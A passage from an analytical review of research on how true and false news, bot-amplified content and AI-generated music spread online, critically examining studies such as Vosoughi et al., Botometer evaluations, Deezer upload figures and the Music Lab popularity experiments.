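Articles in the two groups were about equally likely to collect any given number of Facebook shares. The researchers counted the best two-thirds of simulated memes as high quality because the ratio between the groups was roughly two to one.

The retraction does not affect these figures, but they are of limited use because of how Emergent chose its claims. Reporters found claims in articles that were already circulating, so a story that nobody shared had little chance of entering the data. Suppose that one in ten true stories and one in a hundred false stories attract enough attention for a reporter to notice them, and that the noticed stories then do equally well. The data would show no difference between true and false stories, even though true stories succeed ten times as often. The simulation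 counted every meme, including those that nobody reshared, so its comparison with the Emergent data was mismatched from the start.

The high-quality group also mixes articles supporting true claims with debunkings, which make up more than a third of the group and may be much less popular. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found an average of 27.3 shares for each false story and 7.12 for each debunking, although the researchers may have missed debunkings published outside *Le Monde*, the newspaper whose fact-checks they used. If Facebook users were similarly uninterested in debunkings, including them would have made the high-quality group less popular overall, and articles supporting true claims might have been more popular than articles spreading false ones.

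Counting shares by claim instead of by article could also change the result. Emergent's data contain about eight supporting articles for each true claim and about four for each false one. If every article had been shared equally often, the average true claim would have received about twice as many shares as the average false claim.

Even taken at face value, the data do not show which part of the model is wrong. Quality in the simulation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.67 in the high-quality group and 0.17 in the low-quality group. When a typical meme from each group appears in the same feed, a simulated user is about four times as likely to reshare the better one. Nothing in the Facebook data suggests that real users prefer accurate articles so strongly. The model may fail to match the data because it overstates users' preference for quality, rather than because it underestimates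 the effects of limited attention.

### Fact-checked rumours on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) compared true and false stories on a much larger scale. They collected about 126,000 rumour cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and all its retweets, from Twitter's launch in 2006 to 2017. About 3 million people tweeted these rumours more than 4.5 million times. The researchers searched for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking websites, then traced each reply to the tweet it answered. The six sites agreed 95% to 98% of the time on whether a story was true, false or mixed.

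False stories spread farther and faster than true ones in every category of news, and the difference was largest in politics. The top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after adjusting for the original poster's activity, account age, verified status, and numbers of followers and accounts followed.

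In the four years after the study was published, about 5,000 academic papers cited it and more than 500 news outlets mentioned it, according to The Atlantic's *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*.

Most of the striking numbers describe the few rumours that spread widely, but the typical rumour, true or false, did not spread. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* and found that 84,221 of the cascades, about two-thirds, contained no retweets.

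For a second, smaller sample, Vosoughi and colleagues report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.131 for cascade size, which gives a better idea of the overall difference. This statistic is the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions, so at the size where the groups differed most, the percentage of cascades exceeding that size was 13 points higher for false stories than for true ones. For instance, if 30% of true cascades exceeded it, 43% of false ones did. The difference is substantial, but the groups overlap heavily.

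The unit of comparison also matters, because Vosoughi and colleagues compared cascades, and one story can start many of them. Suppose 2,000 people independently post a true story and each post gets five retweets, while 20 people post a false story and each post gets 200. The average false cascade is more than 30 times as large as the average true one (201 users against 6). But if no user appears twice, the true story has involved 12,000 people and the false one about 4,000.

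The Twitter data offer some evidence for this possibility, since a larger fraction of true stories than of false ones had over 1,000 separate cascades. The researchers also acknowledge an earlier Facebook study of about 4,000 rumours, by Friggeri and colleagues, which found more shares per true rumour than per false one and little difference in depth. They consider it inconclusive because it was smaller, predated the rise of false news after 2013, and measured something different from depth, breadth or speed. The last objection is fair when studying how a single post spreads, but total shares may be a better measure of which stories the public sees most.

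### Novelty as an explanation

Vosoughi and colleagues found that users who spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less, and had joined Twitter more recently than users who spread true ones. They were also less likely to be verified. Some of these differences were tiny, with a gap of only about 0.4 percentage points in the proportion of verified users. But all of them would be expected to help true stories spread, so they don't explain why false stories spread farther. The researchers also found that removing automated accounts left their main conclusions unchanged.

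They proposed novelty as an explanation, because new information is useful to recipients and makes the sharer look well informed. To test this, they took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the preceding 60 days. They used a statistical model to sort the content of all the tweets into 200 topics, then measured how far each rumour's mix of topics differed from that of the tweets the user could have seen.

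False rumours were more novel than true ones on all three measures of novelty. Replies to false rumours also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumours expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

This is suggestive, but Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim that novelty causes retweets. The comparison includes only people who retweeted a rumour, so it cannot show how often people scroll past equally novel posts. A topic model also captures subject matter better than surprise. For example, a false report of a celebrity's death may use the same words as a true one.

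If people do prefer novel falsehoods, the 2017 model omits an essential factor, because its users always lean towards better memes. To reproduce the Twitter result, the model would have to include either users who find false stories more attractive or an outside force that promotes them, such as the inauthentic accounts that Menczer's group studied next.

Engagement ranking is probably not the main cause of the Twitter result, because Twitter did not introduce it until 2016 and the number of false rumours in the data had already peaked once at the end of 2013. Ruling it out entirely would require a separate comparison of true and false stories from the years before 2016. Li and Gao's argument that X's scoring formula speeds up false posts concerns a later system.

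### Cascades of equal size

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false stories also spread through longer chains of people. True stories never spread more than ten retweets from the original post, while false stories reached 19. If this pattern were distinctive, platforms could use it to detect false stories without checking them. For example, they could warn users about any story that has come through a long chain of readers (Stanford News, 2021).

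Jonas Juul of Cornell University and Johan Ugander of Stanford suspected that true and false stories spread in different patterns because they reached audiences of different sizes. Ugander pointed out in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* that a story must branch widely, travel through long chains, or both to reach a large audience. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), they compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, and the differences in shape largely disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, you could not tell from the pattern of retweets which was which.

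A small advantage at each step can produce a large difference in the depth of a cascade. Suppose that each person who posts or retweets a true story prompts 0.5 further retweets on average, and that for a false story the figure is 0.85, which is 70% higher. The average cascade then involves 2 people for the true story and about 6.7 for the false one. The expected number of people ten steps from the original tweet is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 per 1,000 cascades, for the true story and 0.85¹⁰, or about 197 per 1,000, for the false one. The false story therefore reaches about 200 times as many people at the tenth step, even though both stories spread by the same process.

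Comparing cascades of equal size can remove this effect completely. Take cascades of exactly three people. Either two people retweet the original post, or one person retweets it and another retweets that person. Suppose that the number of retweets each person prompts follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events, with average λ. The probabilities are:

- Two retweets of the original: e^(−3λ) × λ² / 2
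- A chain of two retweets: e^(−3λ) × λ²

The chain is twice as likely for any value of λ. A more infectious story produces more large cascades, but the mix of shapes among three-person cascades stays the same. For a Poisson distribution, this is also true for cascades of every other size.

Different ways of spreading can produce cascades of different shapes. When Juul and Ugander used the same method to compare cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, the shapes still differed after they controlled for size. Because the method can detect such differences, it is more informative that they found little difference between true and false news. They conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

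This result is consistent with the finding that false cascades were larger, but it rules out one reason for thinking that falsehoods spread in a special way. It also makes warnings based on long chains look unpromising, since they would flag popular true stories too. A more infectious story may prompt more retweets because people like it more, because its audience is larger, or because the platform displays it more prominently, and the shape of a cascade does not show which.

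### Uncertain chains and selected stories

Another weakness of the depth figures is that they rest on inferred retweet chains. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original poster, even when the user had found the tweet through somebody else. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore inferred the chains from the timing of retweets and from who followed whom, assuming that people retweet only what reaches them through accounts they follow.

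DeVerna and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter by rebuilding about 40,000 of the same cascades. Their method assigns each retweet to an earlier participant at random, favouring accounts that have many followers or that retweeted recently. They tried nine combinations of settings and compared the results with one another and with the original reconstruction. For cascades of more than about 100 people, the original and rebuilt versions shared fewer than a fifth of their links on average. The overall distribution of depth, breadth or virality differed significantly in 122 of 135 comparisons. Giving more weight to recent retweets, for example, made the cascades deeper.

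DeVerna and colleagues do not claim that their reconstructions are more accurate, because nobody has a record of the true chains. They also did not test whether false cascades remain deeper than true ones under the new method. But the number of people in a cascade and the time it took to reach them do not depend on how the chains are drawn, so the finding that false cascades grew larger and faster is better supported than any exact claim about depth. Uncertainty about the chains also affects Juul and Ugander's result, since a poor reconstruction could obscure a real difference in shape.

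A later paper, *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, also found that false rumours on Twitter had larger cascades than true ones. The false cascades lasted longer too, about 150 hours on average compared with 72, and the wording of the false rumours was more negative. Such studies add less when they reuse existing data, and DeVerna and colleagues list several papers that reanalysed the 2018 collection. Agreement among those papers shows that the calculation is repeatable, but it cannot correct any bias in how the stories were selected.

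Such a bias is likely because fact-checkers rarely investigate routine reports of election results or football scores, so the "true" stories in the data are mostly claims that somebody had reason to doubt. False stories that attract no attention probably go unchecked as well. A cascade was also included only if at least one reply linked to a fact-check, which is more likely for popular posts. Juul and Ugander's comparison has the same problem, because matching cascades by size does not add the stories that fact-checkers ignored.

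Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million tweets from 2016 and had three students investigate the results, discarding anything that the fact-checking sites had covered. The students worked independently and agreed on 90% of 13,240 cascades. False stories again spread farther and faster. This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not create the whole difference, but the program was built to find rumours, so ordinary news was still missing. Both samples support at most the conclusion that, among contested claims on Twitter, posts making false ones tended to spread farther than posts making true ones.

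A random sample of all new posts would avoid the problem, but checking it would take a great deal of work. Even among the rumours in the 2018 collection, two-thirds of the original tweets received no retweets, so the checkers would spend most of their time on posts that hardly anyone had seen.

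## Flooding the feed with inauthentic accounts and machine-made content

After the retraction, Menczer's group at Indiana University had a model in which good posts easily beat bad ones, which apparently did not match the data. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, tried to resolve the mismatch by adding inauthentic accounts to the model. The group published a heavily revised version in 2024, with Bao Tran Truong as lead author, as *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*. In both versions, inauthentic accounts can badly degrade what ordinary users see, but the number of accounts needed is very different.

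### Appeal without quality

The 2017 model used a single number for both a meme's quality and its appeal to users. The extended model separates the two. Users choose what to reshare by its appeal and cannot see its quality. Inauthentic accounts post only memes of quality 0, some of which may be very appealing. If a feed holds an accurate post with an appeal of 0.2 and a fabricated one with an appeal of 0.8, a user who reshares one of them picks the fabricated post 80% of the time.

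Two settings describe the manipulation:

- **Infiltration (γ):** the probability that any given user follows any given inauthentic account.
- **Deception (φ):** how much more appealing the inauthentic accounts' posts are than everyone else's.

In the 2019 version, raising the deception parameter φ also makes honest posts worse, because the quality of an ordinary user's post equals its appeal. When φ is 1, the appeal of all posts comes from the same distribution, with an average of 1/3. When φ is 10, the average rises to 10/21 (about 0.48) for inauthentic accounts and falls to 1/12 (about 0.08) for ordinary users. The average quality of new honest posts would therefore fall by three-quarters even if nobody followed an inauthentic account. The 2024 version fixes this by drawing quality and appeal independently and by comparing each result with a network that has no inauthentic accounts.

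### How much infiltration is 1%?

Lou and colleagues found that average quality, diversity and discriminative power all dropped sharply once γ reached about 1%. They describe this level as inauthentic accounts persuading "as little as 1% of the humans" to follow them. Above it, deception made little difference.

The 1% applies to each inauthentic account separately. The main simulations had 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 inauthentic accounts, so at γ = 1% the average user follows ten inauthentic accounts and only three ordinary ones.

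| Infiltration (γ) | Inauthentic accounts followed | Ordinary accounts followed | Inauthentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| 10% | 100 | 3 | 97% |

At the threshold, more than three-quarters of the accounts a typical user follows are fake, so a collapse in quality is unsurprising. The 1% figure is a poor guide to real platforms, where people follow many more than three others.

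The 2024 version is more realistic in this respect. Truong and colleagues took the follower network of 10,006 real Twitter users who often shared news links, each following about 180 others, and added some 500 inauthentic accounts. At γ = 1%, a user follows about five inauthentic accounts, or less than 3% of all the accounts they follow. The sharp threshold at 1% does not reappear in the published results. Average quality falls to less than half its normal level at γ = 10%, when a typical user follows about 50 inauthentic accounts, or 22% of the total.

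The loss exceeds 22% because ordinary users pass the bad posts on. In this version, half of all actions are new posts and half are reshares. Let x be the fraction of a feed that originates with inauthentic accounts, and suppose for simplicity that users reshare at random. Then:

x = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × x

The first term is what arrives directly, and the second is what arrives through ordinary users. Solving the equation gives x ≈ 0.36. The simulated loss is larger, probably because users in the model favour posts that several of their contacts have shared, and inauthentic accounts reshare only one another's posts.

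### Flooding compared with infiltration

Truong and colleagues also tested flooding, in which inauthentic accounts share the same message many times to make it look popular. In their version, the probability that a user reshares a message is proportional to the product of its appeal, the number of times the user's contacts have shared it, and a factor that shrinks as the message ages. If two messages are equally appealing and recent, but the user's contacts have shared the first once and the second 64 times, the user picks the second with probability 64/65, or about 98%.

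The effect on the whole network is much smaller than that figure suggests. The last column of the table below gives average quality as a percentage of its level without inauthentic accounts.

| Infiltration | Flooding | Posts with maximum appeal | Remaining quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 times | No extra | Below 70% |
| 1% | None | All | About 70% |
| 1% | 64 times | All | Below 70% |
| 10% | None | No extra | Below 50% |
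| 10% | 64 times | No extra | 40% |
| 10% | None | All | 40% |
| 10% | 64 times | All | 30% |

At 1% infiltration, a feed of 15 posts receives on average less than one post directly from an inauthentic account, so flooding often has nothing to promote. Flooding also cannot stop ordinary users from posting new material, which in this version is mostly high quality.

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic. They add that novelty, the explanation Vosoughi and colleagues proposed, may therefore not be the main reason false news goes viral. This second inference is weak. Infiltration looks dominant partly because the simulations raised it a thousandfold, from 0.01% to 10%, while the separate tests of flooding and deception kept it at 1%. Nobody has measured where real platforms fall on any of these scales. The simulation also gives ordinary users no preference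 for novel falsehoods as such, so it cannot show how much such a preference matters.

### Making bad posts as popular as good ones

In Lou and colleagues' model, low-quality memes could not become as popular as high-quality ones without inauthentic accounts. With a little infiltration by these accounts and not much deception, the two groups became equally popular, as in the Facebook data from Emergent. With more infiltration or more deception, low-quality memes became more popular than high-quality ones, as in the Twitter data from Vosoughi and colleagues.

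This shows that manipulation could produce either pattern. It is weaker evidence that manipulation did produce them, because the model can make bad posts do worse than good ones, equally well or better, depending on its settings, so it would have fitted almost any data. The Emergent articles were also poor data to fit the model to, because of how reporters chose them.

The 2024 simulations also track how many people see a post without sharing it, which researchers can rarely measure on real platforms. Views outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one. A post with ten times as many reshares as another had about 3.6 times as many viewers if both came from ordinary users, and about 6.3 times as many if both came from inauthentic accounts. If real networks behave the same way, studies that count retweets underestimate how many people the most successful manipulative posts reach.

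### Targeting popular users

Lou and colleagues found that at low infiltration, targeting users with large followings did slightly more harm than recruiting followers at random, especially when people posted little new material and reshared a lot. Above 1% infiltration, targeting popular users did less harm than random recruitment. Truong and colleagues found the same at 10% infiltration. They also found that targeting either liberals or conservatives, or people who often share misinformation, did less harm overall than random recruitment.

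The limited length of the feed explains this. Once all 15 posts in a popular user's feed are worthless, another inauthentic contact cannot make that feed worse, but it could have made someone else's feed worse. The popular user can reshare only one message at a time, so each bad message reduces the others' chance of being reshared. Meanwhile, many less popular users follow few inauthentic accounts and see mostly good posts.

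The result depends on averaging quality over all users. But the targeted users end up worse off, so an operator who wants to influence one party's voters, or a few journalists, would have no reason to spread the effort evenly. The comparison also holds the total number of followers constant, although some people may be much harder to recruit than others.

According to *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, 1% of users saw 70% of the output of Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016. In the model, such concentrated exposure limits the damage to the network as a whole.

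### Bot activity on Twitter

As evidence that inauthentic accounts matter in practice, the Indiana group relied on its own earlier study of Twitter, *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected every public tweet linking to 389,569 articles from 120 low-credibility sources between May 2016 and March 2017, about 13.6 million tweets. They scored the accounts with Botometer, a machine-learning tool from their own laboratory that rates how closely an account resembles known bots (accounts run by software), and counted any account scoring above 0.5 as a bot.

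In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one low-credibility article, 6% counted as bots. These posted 31% of the tweets linking to such articles, or about seven times as many per account as the rest. Among the most active spreaders, 33% counted as bots. People retweeted low-credibility links from suspected bots almost as often as they retweeted them from other people.

Shao and colleagues also found that when suspected bots tweeted an article more often, human tweets of it increased more than proportionally. They found no such pattern for articles by fact-checkers. Lou and colleagues reproduced the pattern in their model, but in a simulation with an infiltration of 50%, meaning that the average user followed half of all the inauthentic accounts.

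This evidence does not establish that bots made the articles popular. Suspected bots were most prominent in the first seconds after an article appeared, which Shao and colleagues interpret as an attempt to start it spreading. But they examined timing only for the 1,000 most viral stories. Software that posts every new article from a website would also act within seconds, including on the many articles that did not spread. An article that people like may also attract more bots as well as more human users.

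Shao and colleagues then removed accounts from a map of retweets and found that removing the small percentage that were most bot-like eliminated nearly all the links to low-credibility articles. This calculation assumes that nobody else would have posted the same links. Removing the most influential accounts, which were mostly not bots, was even more effective.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread farther than true ones even when their analysis excluded bots. Shao and colleagues reply that this analysis covered only fact-checked stories and missed bots that reshared links first posted by people. Other research is divided, and *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* cites studies in which bots were clearly present but had little effect on the conversation.

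### Can anyone count the bots?

All these figures depend on telling bots from people. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that Botometer cannot do this. In April 2018, at the same threshold of 0.5, it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those politicians to the training data. Botometer also classified 60.7% of a public collection of genuine bots as human.

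Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that had identified 9.9% of the followers of German political parties as bots in 2017. Using the same threshold in 2019, they got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, along with others from a second study. Nearly all belonged to ordinary people, and they found none that was posing as a person to manipulate opinion.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when bots are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 14 of them but also flags 46 of the 980 people. It wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the people, and it flags 6% of all accounts as bots, the same figure as in the Twitter sample. Yet 46 of the 60 flagged accounts, or 77%, belong to people.

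Botometer did better in other tests. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, checked more than 4,000 accounts daily for three months. They calculated the probability that a random bot scores higher than a random person, which would be 50% for a detector that guessed at random. They found 85% overall, compared with the 94% Botometer's developers had reported. The figure was 93% for American politicians and mostly English-language bots, but only 76% for German politicians and German bots. Scores for the same account also drifted over time. Since Shao and colleagues studied American news sites, their results may be more reliable than the German ones, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested politicians and self-declared bots, which are easy to classify.

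The problem affects more than one tool. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays and Schutzman (2023) found that very simple rules could match the best detectors on most standard test data because of how researchers had collected and labelled the accounts. Detectors trained on some of these collections did poorly on others.

Shao and colleagues showed that their conclusions held at several thresholds, but changing the threshold does not correct mistakes in the training data. The model by Lou and colleagues has the same weakness, because it sets the number of inauthentic accounts using an estimate, also from Botometer, that 9–15% of Twitter accounts were automated. The criticism applies equally to studies that found bots unimportant, including that of Vosoughi and colleagues, which also used Botometer.

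The more popular a low-credibility article was, the more its tweets came from a small number of very active accounts, some of which posted the same article hundreds of times. This finding does not depend on Botometer. Whether software or enthusiasts ran these few accounts, they supplied much of what other users could see.

### AI-made music on Deezer

Generative AI lets one person produce thousands of different items instead of repeating the same one. The music streaming service Deezer has an unusually clear record of this because it has run a detector for AI-generated tracks since January 2025. At that time it was receiving about 10,000 of them a day, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

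Deezer has published several updates since. The 2025 figures below come from *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (Deezer, 2025), published in September, and a survey release that November (Deezer, 2025). The 2026 figures come from *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (Deezer, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

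| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| July 2026 | 90,000 | 50% (peak days) | 90,000 |

The figures are rounded, but the number of non-AI tracks has barely changed since November 2025. AI music has added to human-made music rather than replacing it.

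Despite this, AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. Deezer classified up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, and says fraud is the main reason people upload such tracks. If 85% of streams of AI tracks are still fraudulent, genuine plays of these tracks make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

Deezer attributes the low figure to its policy of keeping detected AI tracks out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. The company says it has excluded more than 42 million tracks and will add a setting by the end of the year that lets users remove AI music from their searches too (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

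The policy is a plausible explanation, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. New uploads compete with the entire catalogue, including decades of famous songs, and most new human-made tracks probably attract few listeners too. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human-made tracks that unknown artists uploaded on the same day, or recommend some AI tracks and not others.

The detector may also miss some of the most successful AI music. Deezer says it is 99.8% accurate, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that the company's researchers acknowledged it can recognise only songs made with certain tools. Any track it misses counts as human-made in the upload and streaming figures and remains eligible for recommendation.

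### AI-made is not the same as low quality

Deezer's detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound, most of which people cannot hear. It identifies how a track was made regardless of its quality, so it would exclude even an excellent AI song. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that much of the AI music was essentially spam, a judgement as much about why people upload it as about how it sounds.

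In a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 adults could not tell two AI songs from one human-made song. Someone who guessed at random whether each song was AI-made would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If that was the task, the respondents did worse than chance, which can't be explained just by AI and human music sounding alike. The AI songs may have been especially convincing, and two songs cannot represent tens of thousands of daily uploads. But the test does show that at least some AI music can pass as human-made.

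The respondents also cared about a song's origin for its own sake, since 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music. A listener may enjoy a song and still object to how it was made. Deezer's figures are therefore evidence about what happens to mass-produced content, and only indirect evidence about low-quality content.

### Supply and distribution

In the 2017 model, every new post goes into the feeds of the author's contacts, so more new posts mean a heavier information load (μ). On Deezer, a new track reaches listeners only when they search for it, follow a link, or receive it as a recommendation, so uploads can double without listeners noticing. When a platform controls distribution like this, the number of new items is a poor measure of the load on users' attention.

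AI music can find an audience on other services, though it is unclear how listeners come across it. The Star reports that AI-generated bands were drawing millions of streams on Spotify, and that listeners were not told how the music was made. According to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*, 43% of people switching to Deezer from other services already had AI tracks in their playlists. That figure would include someone with one AI track among a thousand songs, who may have found it through a recommendation, a friend or a search.

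In the Indiana model, inauthentic accounts can do nothing until people follow them, which is why infiltration has the largest effect. But according to Li and Gao, X's system takes about half of its candidate posts from accounts the user does not follow. On X, an operator therefore needs the ranking system to select its posts more than it needs followers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such recommendations could change how well each tactic works.

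Extra content can also harm good work even if it never becomes popular. A music service might test new tracks with a fixed total number of plays, which gives each track 100. If uploads double, each gets 50. For a song that 10% of listeners would save, the typical error in the measured rate rises from 3 percentage points to about 4.2, which makes the song harder to distinguish from one that only 5% would save. To restore the original accuracy, the service would have to play untested tracks to its listeners twice as often or reject half of the uploads before anyone hears them.

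## When ranking by popularity helps or hurts quality

A popularity ranking puts the most-chosen items at the top of a list, where more people will see them. Later users benefit from early users' judgement if those users chose well, but if early choices were largely luck, the ranking gives lucky items a lasting advantage. The 2017 model by Qiu and colleagues cannot show which effect is stronger, because its feeds have no ranking. Later models can show this, as can an experiment in which thousands of people chose songs.

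### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Measuring how much of a hit's success is luck would require rerunning history to see whether the same songs became hits. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

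The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time assigning visitors at random to one of nine groups. One group of about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs, so they chose independently. The other eight groups, or "worlds", had about 700 people each, who also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

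In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top for visitors who saw download counts. The table gives the results listed in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. The last column is the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For visitors who saw no counts, the researchers split the group in half and compared the halves.

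| Experiment | Counts visible | Inequality | Difference between worlds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random order | No | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, random order | Yes | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 2, random order | No | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 2, sorted by downloads | Yes | 0.51 | 1.3 |

Visible download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. With 48 songs, the average song's share of downloads was about 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is more than half of that share. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

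Sorting the list by popularity concentrated attention. Salganik and Watts (2009) found in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that visitors who saw counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song when the order was random, and almost 50% when the list was sorted. However, the second experiment, which used the sorted list, also had a different layout and a different crowd (74% female, compared with 36% in the first). Unpredictability rose by about 50% between the two experiments, but the rise fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect of visible counts within each experiment is therefore better established than the extra effect of sorting.

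"Quality" in Music Lab means popularity among people who chose independently, so it measures the taste of a particular audience. For a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 older and more international visitors, whose preferences correlated only weakly (0.37) with those of participants in the second. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two worlds.

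### Better choices, unpredictable winners

Although visible popularity made the winners harder to predict, it may have helped visitors find songs they liked. In the second experiment, visitors downloaded 40% of the songs they played if they saw the sorted counts and 39% if they did not. In the third, which also used a sorted list, they downloaded 19% with counts and 14% without. Either the visitors who saw counts heard better songs, or they were more willing to download a song because it was popular.

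Krumme and colleagues argue that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their direct evidence is weak because it comes from visitors who saw no download counts. But a simulation based on this assumption closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of the real experiments.

They then ran the simulation for 100,000 listens, forty times as many as in a typical world. Downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens, which suggests that the sorted list increasingly led people to better songs. The differences between worlds almost vanished when counts were hidden, as expected when chance averages out over many choices, but shrank only slightly when counts were visible. Popularity ranking can therefore improve the average choice even if luck still determines which of the good songs becomes most popular.

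Researchers disagree about how long a lead gained by luck lasts. *Leading the Herd Astray* inverted the download counts in a similar music market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not keep the inverted ranking.

Van de Rijt argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that gaps between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. In every past experiment he reanalysed, the better options gained popularity even though participants first saw information that heavily favoured worse ones. In his new experiment, which had more choices per trial, the better option eventually won every time. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, also reports experimental evidence that social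 influence need not make success unpredictable.

These findings are compatible if correction is slow. A typical Music Lab world ended after about 1,000 downloads, or roughly 20 per song, which left little time for a good song to recover from a bad start. Correction also requires people to keep coming across the better option, which is harder for posts because most have only a few hours to find an audience, while a song can find one years after its release.

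### Mixing popularity with quality

Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market of 1,000 items to find out how much weight popularity should have. Each item has a quality q, a random number between 0 and 1. Users choose one item at a time, in one of two ways:

- With probability b, the user chooses by popularity. An item's chance is proportional to r^(−s), where r is its popularity rank.
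- With probability 1 − b, the user chooses by quality. An item's chance is proportional to q.

The popularity share b is the fraction of choices that depend on popularity. The rank exponent s controls how steeply attention falls with rank. At s = 0, a popularity-based choice is equally likely to land on any rank. At s = 1, the top item is twice as likely to be chosen as the second and ten times as likely as the tenth.

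The researchers measured the average quality of all the items chosen, counting an item once for each time someone chose it. If b = 0, an item of quality 0.9 gets three times as many choices as one of quality 0.3, and the average is

∫q² dq / ∫q dq = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If b = 1, quality plays no part. The item at the top is as likely to be bad as good, so the average is 1/2.

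Between these extremes, some popularity weighting can push the average above 2/3. In a preprint under the same title, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) found the highest average quality at s = 1 and b ≈ 0.4, after a million choices. The published version used 100 million choices and put the best value at b ≈ 0.3, still near s = 1. It describes the favourable range as narrow. Popularity weighting only lowered average quality when s was below 1, and tended to lower it at s = 3.

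In this model, popularity can help because individual users judge quality poorly. Someone choosing by quality is only twice as likely to pick the best item as one of average quality. The ranking combines thousands of their judgements, so a user who picks from the top of a well-ordered list can do much better than one who judges alone.

The size of the improvement depends on s. The table below shows how popularity-based choices are distributed among 1,000 items. The last column gives the average quality of those choices if the items were ranked perfectly by quality.

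| Rank exponent (s) | Choices going to the top item | Choices going to the top five | Average quality if the order is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 13% | 31% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 61% | 89% | 1.00 |

At s = 0.5, users spread their popularity-based choices so widely that even a perfect list is no better than judging by quality, which gives an average of 0.67. At s = 1, a perfect list gives 0.87. With s = 1 and b = 0.3, the overall average could reach 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.73, which is a modest gain over 0.67 even under ideal conditions.

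### How early luck becomes permanent

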